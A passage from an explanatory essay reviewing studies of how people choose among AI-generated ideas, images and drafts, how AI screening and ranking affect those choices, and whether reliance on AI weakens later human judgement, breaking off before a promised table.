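Groups whose members worked alone had three times as many good ideas as groups whose members worked together, but their favourites were no better. In both kinds of group, the favourites were not significantly better than the group's average idea, so picking at random would have worked about as well. Across all groups, the number of good ideas had almost no correlation with the originality of the favourites (0.02). The students were still satisfied with their picks, rating them 6.6 out of 9 when they had worked alone and 7.4 when they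 had worked together.

If selection accuracy is really this close to zero, a longer list doesn't help, because the expected quality of the pick is the pool's average quality.

However, the experiment is a weaker test of how people use a rich pool than the table suggests, because students who worked alone picked from their own ideas, not from the group's 57. Each of them had roughly 20 ideas, of which 4 or 5 were good, while the groups that worked together had 27, of which about 4 were good, so nobody chose from a pool with three times as many good ideas. But this doesn't explain why the favourites were no better than average.

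Rietzschel suspected that people consider only the ideas they remember liking. In the video recordings, groups often leafed quickly through their sheets until someone named a favourite. Rietzschel therefore ran a second experiment in which 55 students worked alone for 15 minutes and then chose their single best idea. Some had to sort their ideas before choosing. Those who crossed out ideas that weren't good enough kept 10 on average, while those who marked ideas that were good enough kept about 6. Half of the students were also told that a good idea is both original and feasible. None of these instructions significantly improved the final choice, which was still no better than chance. But each combination of instructions had only about nine students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

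Unlike the participants in both experiments, people choosing among AI-written drafts did not write the options themselves. In another of Rietzschel's experiments, people picked from lists that earlier participants had written. Telling them what counted as a good idea did not improve their choices either.

### Feasible ideas and original ones

Among the 55 students, those whose instructions mentioned originality rated it as more important than the others did (3.3 against 2.7 out of 5). Students rated the importance of feasibility at about 4.1 whether or not their instructions mentioned it. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, conclude that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A University of Groningen research summary, which lists the same team's 2010 paper on choosing between creativity and impact, reports that people tend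 to set original ideas aside.

This preference for feasible ideas over original ones is sometimes reasonable. One of the most original suggestions in the first experiment was to use hypnosis to improve students' concentration, and one of the most feasible was a stricter ban on mobile phones in exams. A department that wants results by next term has good reason to choose the ban. The preference does harm when someone generates fifty drafts to find an unusual one and then picks the most familiar.

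A preference for feasible ideas also can't fully explain the poor choices in these two experiments, because the ideas the students chose were not significantly more feasible than average. The students may have found feasibility hard to judge, or not looked closely at most of their ideas.

People can pick original ideas better than chance in some conditions. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* (2020) describes two experiments that compared people who chose intuitively with people who deliberated. The intuitive choosers picked more original and creative ideas, though not more useful ones, and only their picks beat the pool's average on originality and creativity. This is possibly because deliberation gives people time to think of objections, and original ideas invite more of them. Deliberating may therefore help people catch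 wrong answers without helping them spot original ideas.

### An AI partner that takes the initiative

A person who generates ideas with a chatbot has to choose from a pool that both contributed to. In *When working closely with AI backfires*, Przegalińska describes a 2026 experiment conducted with three co-authors. They had 221 employees from Germany and the Netherlands develop a business idea with an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For some employees, the assistant acted as an equal partner. It opened the conversation, offered ideas unprompted and encouraged equal contributions. For the others, it waited for questions and deferred to the person.

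Each employee then picked the best idea from their own session and wrote a plan for carrying it out. Trained raters with business expertise gave the picks an average of 2.76 out of 5 when the assistant had acted as a partner and 3.24 when it had waited. The gap nearly disappeared among employees whose pool of ideas was highly original.

Przegalińska attributes the worse choices to fragmented attention. Employees with the active partner had to follow and reply to its suggestions while evaluating ideas, which made it harder to judge the ideas carefully. In this explanation, highly original ideas are interesting enough to regain people's attention. But Przegalińska describes no measure of attention, and at least three other explanations fit the result.

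The active assistant may have produced worse pools of ideas. If it filled the list with mediocre suggestions of its own, people would have ended up with worse ideas even if they chose just as well. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare each pick with the average and the best idea in the same pool, much as Rietzschel compared favourites with each group's average.

People may also have found it awkward to turn down a partner's suggestions. If so, employees with the active assistant should have chosen its ideas over their own more often, which could be checked in the chat records. Or they may have thought less about the problem because the assistant was doing much of the work, and so understood it less well when they judged the ideas. In that case, the people who contributed least should have made the worst choices.

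The finding about original pools is inconclusive because the researchers did not assign the pools at random. People with original pools may have been more capable or more interested, and even a careless choice scores well when most of the ideas in a pool are strong. A cleaner experiment would have people work with one version of the assistant or the other, then give them all the same finished list to choose from.

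Employees who drew heavily on the assistant's suggestions wrote better plans overall, and working with the active partner lowered the quality of plans mainly among people who used little of what it had written. Employees chose how much to use, so this is only a correlation. Przegalińska advises organisations to keep AI in a consulting role when people make evaluative decisions. This takes little effort and would help under any of the four explanations.

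### Favouring the middle of a set

Image generators often show several versions of a picture in a grid. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether people choosing from such a grid favour designs near the middle of the range. Despite the title, they made the posters by hand to control how much the designs differed. They arranged the posters for each of eight themes on a scale from −3 (very sparse) to +3 (very busy).

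Fifty people aged 18 to 35 saw sets of eight posters and picked their favorite from each. A varied set had two posters from the middle of the scale and one from each of the other six steps. A uniform set had only posters between −1 and +1 on that scale. People chose one of the two central posters 56% of the time in the varied sets and 34% of the time in the uniform sets, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

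Chen and Jiao explain this with ensemble perception, the ability to take in the average of a group of objects at a glance. They propose that people form an impression of the average poster and then tend to choose posters close to it, even when they mean to follow their own taste. If so, a generator that produced more varied images would not lead people to make equally varied choices.

The comparison between the varied and uniform sets is weaker than it looks because each uniform set contained four posters at or very near the middle of the scale, but the researchers counted only two of them as central. If people picked the other two equally often, about 68% of their choices in the uniform sets were middling posters, which is more than in the varied sets. Random choice would land on one of those four posters 50% of the time, so the preference for the middle would still be stronger in the varied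 sets relative to chance (31 points above it, compared with 18 in the uniform sets). But the 34% reported for the two central posters in the uniform sets could be low largely because people divided their choices among near-copies.

The 56% in the varied sets does not depend on this comparison, but it has other possible explanations. Chen and Jiao acknowledge that it fits the compromise effect, in which people favour an option between two extremes. Participants may also just have liked moderately busy posters better than bare or crowded ones. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. If people liked it less at the edge, the rest of the set must be influencing them.

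Participants gave similar reasons for choosing central posters and other posters. For example, they called the poster "more attractive" in 46% of central choices and 43% of the rest. Chen and Jiao take this as a sign that people are unaware of the bias, but people who really preferred moderate designs would have answered the same way.

Nobody measured which posters were better, so choosing a central one can't be called an error. For the fundraiser, preferring central letters would reduce donations only if the letters that raise the most money are unusual.

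### What choosing adds to generated images

If people choose badly because they lack expertise, professionals should do better. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years' experience in visual art, with 49 laypeople of similar education. Participants wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, an image generator from 2023. One task was to copy a reference image as closely as possible, and the other was to make an image as different from it as possible. Each prompt produced four images, and participants had 30 seconds to pick the best one for the task. The researchers used software to measure how similar each image was to the reference.

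The artists' images were slightly better on both tasks, but the artists were no better than the laypeople at picking from each set of four. The images in each set were very similar, with an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other, so the experiment shows little about how well artists would choose from a varied set. It does suggest that when a generator keeps returning near-copies, rewriting the prompt is a better use of time than studying the results.

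Picking the best output matters more when the outputs vary. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) made more than 3,000 images with three generators (Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion) and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. They later ran the prompts behind 39 of these at least 11 more times each and kept 482 new images without filtering them for realism. Visitors to a website then judged whether each image was a real photograph. The study rated an image as more realistic when fewer people recognised it as AI-made.

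The hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the unfiltered ones, but only 18 of the 39 were harder to recognise than all dozen unfiltered images from the same prompt. Random picking would have achieved this in about 3 cases. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the researchers picked, because they chose the 39 images to range from easy to hard to recognise, rather than sampling their picks at random.

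Human selection therefore improved the realism of images from 2024 considerably, but for more than half of the prompts, at least one of a dozen new images was even more realistic. Someone with an easy and accurate way to measure quality could do better by generating more images and testing them all.

Kamali and colleagues had an advantage over the brainstorming students because they were compiling a catalogue of telltale flaws, such as extra fingers and shadows that point in different directions, so they knew what to look for. They could also judge realism by looking at the picture, as the website's visitors did, whereas a fundraiser can't tell from reading a letter how much money it will raise.

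### A list with impossible suggestions

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested how people use a list when they can take as many items as they like. In the study, 992 people talked daily with a language model about their relationships for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had information from a survey they had completed, and some used one that had neither.

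After the last conversation, participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip. They could open a window with 20 AI assistant suggestions that the researchers had prepared in advance. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a person submitted.

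Personalisation made no significant difference to the number of impossible suggestions people submitted. Compared with people whose model had no information about them, those whose model had a memory submitted 0.12 more on average, and those whose model had the survey submitted 0.17 more. People whose model had a memory also submitted about 0.5 additional plausible suggestions, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests.

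The test is promising because the researchers know which items are bad, which they rarely do when judging ideas. But some of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips, so participants who submit these uses may be relying on knowledge instead of blind trust.

The payment rule also encouraged people to submit suggestions they doubted. Participants expected 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. The instructions said they could copy suggestions without penalty. Someone who did not expect to find 20 good uses would lose no money by including a bad one. Charging people for each impossible suggestion, as the film experiments did for wrong answers, would make it clearer which suggestions they thought were plausible.

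### Good ideas and good-looking ones

The judges in most of these experiments scored ideas that nobody had tried, so even their scores measure how good an idea looks. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked such scores against results. In their earlier study, expert reviewers had rated research ideas about language models, some from human experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 24 of them from the AI system and 19 from people. They spent 103 hours on it on average and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects on the same 10-point scales:

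| | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

As written proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After people carried them out, the AI ideas scored lower on all four, but these differences were not significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas therefore lost their lead, but the results don't establish that the human ideas were better.

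The winner's curse cannot easily explain this, because the researchers assigned ideas at random instead of picking the top-rated ones. The reviewers seem to have overrated the AI ideas as a group. The people carrying out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours versus 113), but reviewers found their code just as good and their projects just as faithful to the original idea.

If readers overrate everything an AI system writes by the same amount, they can still rank its drafts correctly, but they will misjudge how those drafts compare with a colleague's. The ranking seems to have been poor as well. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the work. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, although 24 ideas are too few to measure it precisely.

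Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the study shows little about the quality of current models' ideas. Its evidence about the reviewers is more likely to remain relevant, because people still have to decide which ideas to pursue before anyone has tried them.

### Rating the same idea twice

Judges also rate the same idea differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one was a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the scientist's field. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the scientists did not know that an idea would be repeated.

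Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the word "drift" in the title overstates the evidence for a general change in standards. Individual ratings changed much more, both up and down, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice.

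Low reliability limits how accurately people can pick the best ideas. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, a single rating can correlate with true quality at no more than the square root of 0.59, or about 0.77. Averaging two ratings from separate occasions would raise the limit to about 0.86. These figures are rough for anyone choosing from a list, because each scientist rated only one idea twice. The 0.59 therefore partly reflects differences in how generous the scientists were, and one person's ranking of fifty drafts could be less consistent.

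Unstable ratings can also make an AI system seem to improve. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system to pick ideas that matched the scientists' first ratings. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the rating of an idea that had not changed rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers corrected for that rise, no improvement remained. The fundraiser could use the same safeguard by including last year's letter in every batch of new drafts and tracking its rating.

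Rating the drafts twice reduces only the errors that vary from one reading to the next, so a reader who is always impressed by polished prose will be impressed both times. To find out whether the polish raises money, the charity would have to send a few of the letters to small random samples of donors and compare the donations.

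## Experiments in which AI narrows or ranks the options

If people judge long lists poorly, an AI system could read the list first and pass on only the best options. In the earlier example, a hurried reader of 100 letters chose one worth 0.75 standard deviations above average, and a careful reader of ten chose one worth 0.92. Suppose instead that a machine with a selection accuracy of 0.4 cuts the 100 letters to ten, and the careful reader, with an accuracy of 0.6, chooses from those. If the machine and the reader make unrelated mistakes, the chosen letter is worth about 1.5 standard deviations above average.

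But the fundraiser now relies on the machine twice, to write the letters and to choose which ones to read. The fundraiser can still reject bad letters on the shortlist, but won't see any good ones the machine left off. If the machine gets the charity's work wrong, it may also repeat the error in every letter and then fail to detect it when ranking them. And if the machine and the fundraiser both favor polished prose, they will tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the second reading adds less than the calculation suggests.

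### Losing good ideas to save time

Companies that invite the public to submit ideas can receive thousands per contest. In *Can AI Help in Ideation?* (2024), Bell, Pescher and colleagues tested ways to screen 4,191 ideas from 21 such contests. They counted an idea as good if it had made the contest's shortlist. Even the best earlier models could not reproduce the experts' choice of the best ideas, but a simple statistical model could remove many ideas that experts considered bad.

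The researchers plotted the results as an "idea screening efficiency curve", which shows the share of good ideas lost for each share of all ideas removed. The best version removed 44% of all ideas and lost 14% of the good ones, whereas removing the same number at random would lose 44% of the good ones on average.

If a contest receives 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, the screen at this point on the curve removes 440, including 14 good ones. The experts then read the remaining 560, of which 86 are good, so the share of good ideas rises from 10% to about 15%. If each idea takes five minutes to read, the screen saves about 37 hours, or 2.6 hours for each good idea lost. That is a good trade for a company that needs a dozen decent suggestions, but it could be a very bad one for a company looking for a single breakthrough.

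The same team's *Smarter Idea Selection* (2026) reports that managers typically accept losing up to 15% of good ideas to remove a quarter of the pool, or up to 30% to remove half. The 44% cut is well within those limits. For managers unwilling to lose any winner, the team built a two-step screen that removed 21% of ideas without losing a first-place idea. However, if each of the 21 contests had one winner, this result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 13% for first-place ideas.

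The most useful single indicator was "word atypicality", or how much an idea's vocabulary differs from the words common in its contest. Ideas with unusual wording were often vague or off-topic. But an original idea may also need unusual words, so Bell and colleagues advise removing fewer ideas in new fields. The curve doesn't show how often the screen removes ideas that would have succeeded, because it measures agreement with experts, who may have overlooked the same ideas.

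### Recommendations with and without reasons

AI can also advise on each option without hiding any. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a 2024 field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals for improving access to healthcare. The screeners were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each proposal, or the same recommendation with written reasons. They had two and a half minutes per proposal, on a timer.

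Proposals had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners considered three of them objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and relied on technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the proposal was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

With AI advice, people were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The increase was 6.5 points for recommendations alone and 11.5 points for recommendations with reasons. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, including those of people who could not see it:

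| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made people about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI's rejections on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. A persuasive explanation may have more influence on subjective criteria because screeners can check an application for evidence of a prototype, but nothing in it settles whether the proposal deserves a reviewer's time. Experts deferred to rejections about as much as non-experts did.

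The overall rise in rejections depended partly on how strict the researchers had made GPT-4. The organisers wanted to remove more than half of the entries, so the researchers chose a threshold at which GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48. People were also more likely to pass a proposal when GPT-4 recommended passing it, so a more lenient threshold might have raised the number that got through. Whoever sets such a threshold influences the final decisions that people make.

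Following the advice more often was not necessarily a mistake. In the first version of the study, people who saw only recommendations chose better proposals, as rated by outside judges, than people in either other condition. The later *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), based on 3,002 decisions, reports that both kinds of advice led to better decisions than unaided screening, but that adding reasons did not improve quality further. In the newest version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without reasons led to an improvement. Reasons led people to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions disagree on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but none found that adding reasons improved on the recommendation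 alone.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Participants who saw written reasons and clicked more were more likely to overrule objective rejections, which the researchers interpret as closer scrutiny. But these participants may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence for their own view.

### Picking one research idea

Choosing the best option is harder than removing weak ones. A reward model is an AI system trained to score outputs, often so that another system can learn from the scores. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one to score research ideas and compared it with 23 existing systems. In one test, each system compared an idea from an accepted conference paper with one from a rejected paper. The best existing system preferred the accepted idea 62.8% of the time and the new model 67.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

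If scores and quality follow bell curves, these rates correspond to selection accuracies of about 0.39 and 0.53. Both accuracies are probably too high for an ordinary list, because the researchers left out pairs with similar review scores.

The researchers then had language models write seven ideas on each of 60 topics. Their reward model and three other systems each picked one idea per topic, and two human experts compared the picks. Leaving out ties, their model's pick beat a general-purpose reward model's in 81.6% of comparisons, GLM-5.2's in 68.8% and GPT-5.5's in 63.3%. The first result was clearly significant, the second was borderline, and the third was not significant.

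This test compared machines only with each other, not with a human picker or random choice, so it can't show how much any of them helped. Also, nobody carried out the ideas. In a separate test with four ideas of known rank, the new model found the best one about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who read only its top choice would still miss the best idea more often than not.

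Most existing systems clearly separated the worst submissions from other rejected ones, but struggled to tell good ideas from better ones. They also missed some serious faults. When Xin and colleagues submitted 50 ideas from papers that were already public, four systems wrongly rated 42% to 100% of them as novel. The system that rated all 50 as novel had retrieved the original paper for 80% of them. A system that catches one kind of bad idea therefore can't be trusted to catch another kind without a separate test.

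### Preferring AI-written work

AI models that judge ideas may also favour AI-written ones. On pairs containing one human-written and one AI-written idea, eight general-purpose reward models agreed with human experts only 8% to 41% of the time, which is below chance. Xin and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards AI-written content. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 79% of the same pairs, so the bias does not affect every model equally.

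If an AI system wrote all fifty appeal letters, this bias might not affect their ranking much. It would matter if the charity also included a colleague's draft or last year's letter. The model could then remove the best letter because a person wrote it, and the fundraiser would see a shortlist of similar machine-written drafts with no sign that anything was missing.

### Picking one image

An image generator could make several pictures, and another model could judge which one the user sees. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested models as judges on 300 requests for culturally specific scenes, each with three or four finished images. Human raters had already scored each image from 0 to 1 on how well it met the request, and the judges did not see these scores.

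| How the image was chosen | Average human rating | Share of picks rated below the set's average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 43% |
| SmolVLM2, a very small model | 0.66 | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model | 0.77 | 36% |
| CLIP, a program that scores how well images match text | 0.80 | 28% |
| Always the highest-rated image | 0.93 | 0% |

Qwen3-VL-4B achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over random choice. It chose the first image it saw 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice for 60% of requests. When asked for a picture of a Chilean family lunch, it chose an image rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83, depending only on which came first.

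Showing the model the images in three orders and taking a majority vote raised its improvement over random choice from 0.04 to 0.065. When the model chose the same image in all three orders, its picks were better than random by 0.14. On the remaining requests, they were slightly worse than random.

However, when the two small models chose the same image, Qwen3-VL-4B's picks were worse than random, possibly because both models favoured images near the start. As with panels of AI advisers, agreement is good evidence only if the judges tend to make different mistakes.

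A version with twice as many parameters (8 billion) showed almost no preference for the first image and achieved about half of the possible improvement. The order of the images still changed its choice for 43% of requests. Seo tested no larger or proprietary models, so these error rates should not be applied to the best current systems. But a charity can easily reuse the method by giving its ranking system the same fifty letters in several orders and checking whether the same ones rank highest.

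### Taking choices away

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, studied how people respond when a machine removes options. They had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the nine scored rounds, it never removed the right action.

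People with one option made better and faster decisions than people with more options, because they had little chance of choosing badly. But they also felt less autonomous, and this gap grew over time. After the ninth round, they rated their autonomy at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 4.8 to 5.1 for the others. They also came to find the work less meaningful (about 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.4), but their reported motivation did not differ significantly.

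Most of the loss of autonomy came from having no choice at all. People with two options did not feel significantly less autonomous than people with six, so a shortlist need not make people feel that they are merely approving the AI's decision. But cutting six options to four or two did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The researchers had kept the wrong actions that people chose most often in an earlier study, so they mostly removed options that people would have rejected anyway. Removing obviously bad drafts may likewise save the fundraiser time without improving the final choice, unless the fundraiser uses that time to read the remaining drafts more carefully.

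Among people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions. Faas and colleagues see this as a reason to protect autonomy. But participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two questions was whether they could prevent crashes independently, so success may have made people feel autonomous rather than autonomy making them more accurate.

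The right action was always available in the scored rounds, so the experiment could not measure the main danger of screening, which is that the system removes the right action. If a fallible system leaves only one option, a person can be no more accurate than the system. If it leaves two, the person can still choose the right action when the system ranks it second, but not when the system has removed it.

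### Removing the worst and naming the best

The evidence supports using a machine to remove clearly bad options, provided that someone has tested it on the kind of fault it is meant to catch. There is much less support for letting it choose the best one, partly because the best option is much more likely to be ranked in the top half than first. If a machine ranks fifty fundraising letters with a selection accuracy of 0.4, for example, the best letter has about an 83% chance of being in the top 25 but only about a 10% chance of being first.

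The charity can reduce the remaining risk by reading a random sample of the letters the machine rejected. It can also have a person screen first and the machine point out decisions to reconsider. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends this second approach for literature reviews, in which researchers decide from titles and abstracts which studies to keep. Language models flagged studies that people had wrongly excluded, although the paper notes that measuring the benefit still needs a separate study. Having a person screen first saves less reading than having the machine do it, but a person sees every option before it is discarded.

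## Surveys and trials on whether reliance weakens later judgement

A fundraiser who lets a machine write and rank appeal letters gets less practice at judging them. It is easy to confuse the claim that people think less while they use AI with the claim that they judge worse afterwards, when they work without it, but the first can be true without the second. Someone who does a charity's accounts with a calculator does less arithmetic that day but may be just as good at it the next.

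Thinking less can also be sensible, since checking a reliable system is seldom worth the effort. Weaker judgement is harder to justify, because it would make the fundraiser worse both at working alone and at spotting the machine's errors. The experiments on accepting wrong answers can't show whether reliance weakens judgement, because they tested people who had the advice in front of them.

### What people report about their own thinking

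Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. The workers described 936 examples of using AI at work. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), workers with more confidence in the AI tended to report less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

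This is evidence for the first claim only, because the survey asked about effort during a task and did not test how well anyone worked without AI. Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into the work and overseeing the task. Someone who switches from drafting to checking may think less overall but more about errors.

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) studied critical thinking in general by surveying 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media. They answered 23 questions about their use of AI, their critical thinking and their cognitive offloading, such as using digital devices to remember things. The critical thinking questions drew partly on an established test and partly on people's descriptions of themselves. People who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. Younger people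 used AI more than older people and also scored lower.

The strength of this link is uncertain because the paper gives two values for the same correlation, −0.49 and −0.68. The first would mean that AI use accounts for about 24% of the variation in critical thinking scores, and the second about 46%. In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another one and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the table on critical thinking scores and the table on "deep thinking activities" still have identical rows for education and gender. The text also presents the critical thinking table as evidence about AI use, although the table has no row for AI use.

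Better-educated participants used AI less and scored higher, which could produce a negative correlation between AI use and scores even if AI had no effect. But if the weaker set of correlations is right, adjusting for education only changes this correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42, so education is not the main explanation within this sample. Nearly half of the participants had doctorates, so they were not typical of the public.

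In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it in their coursework and three habits of thought. Students who trusted AI more used it more. Students whose routine use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on the wish to understand why something works.

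Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, apparently because they used AI more. Earlier experience with AI did not protect students from it. But the survey covered only habits, so a student who reported little reflection might still have been good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why the surveys cannot show direction

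These results don't show whether using AI weakens students' habits of thought or whether students with weak habits are more likely to use AI. A heavy workload could also lead students both to use AI and to think less about each assignment.

More elaborate statistics do not remove the difficulty. Choudhuri and colleagues fitted a model in which trust leads to use and use leads to weaker habits, but they took the direction of these effects from their theory. They acknowledge that the survey shows associations, not causes. They also propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which AI use weakens habits and weak habits increase reliance. If such a cycle exists, a survey that questions each student once cannot separate the two effects.

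Gerlich estimated that cognitive offloading accounted for about 60% of the link between AI use and critical thinking. This estimate assumes that AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens thinking. The same correlations could be broken down under the reverse assumption, that weaker thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI.

Self-reports may also be inaccurate, because people don't necessarily know how hard or how well they think. A careful student may notice more gaps in their own understanding than a careless one, and so rate their own reflection lower. Choudhuri and colleagues ran statistical checks and found no sign that the shared survey format explained their results, but these checks would not detect students who sincerely misjudge their own habits.

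Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly as their use of AI changes, or by randomly assigning some of them to use it. None of the three surveys did either.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Hospital records avoid the problem of self-report because they contain what doctors found. A standard measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

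In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

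In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their centres introduced AI software and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by widely varying amounts. A comment published with the study, quoted by Scimex, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

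Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made the estimated effect of AI slightly larger, so these differences don't explain the fall, but others might. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and Sánchez lists the mix of cases, the season and general trends over time as possible explanations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout the same autumn and winter, so it cannot rule these out.

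It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a precise comparison, but the figures suggest that the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial asked what happens after doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate:

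| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The confidence intervals include a lasting fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, so the study could have missed a loss slightly smaller than the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during their roughly two years in the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

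Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss of skill is temporary. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no loss of unaided skill. Doctors continued to improve at finding adenomas in examinations without AI, especially those who were already good at it, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). Three years of ordinary experience could account for some of the improvement. The letter also points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI, and suggests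 that the software distracts them with trivial growths. Such distraction would be a harm during use, and could occur even if doctors' unaided skill were intact.

The software might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so a few talented ones could have produced the difference.

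### Ten minutes of help

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between people or seasons. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through the same series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

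Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and a wrong answer cost nothing, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up. The table shows the results for the last three problems:

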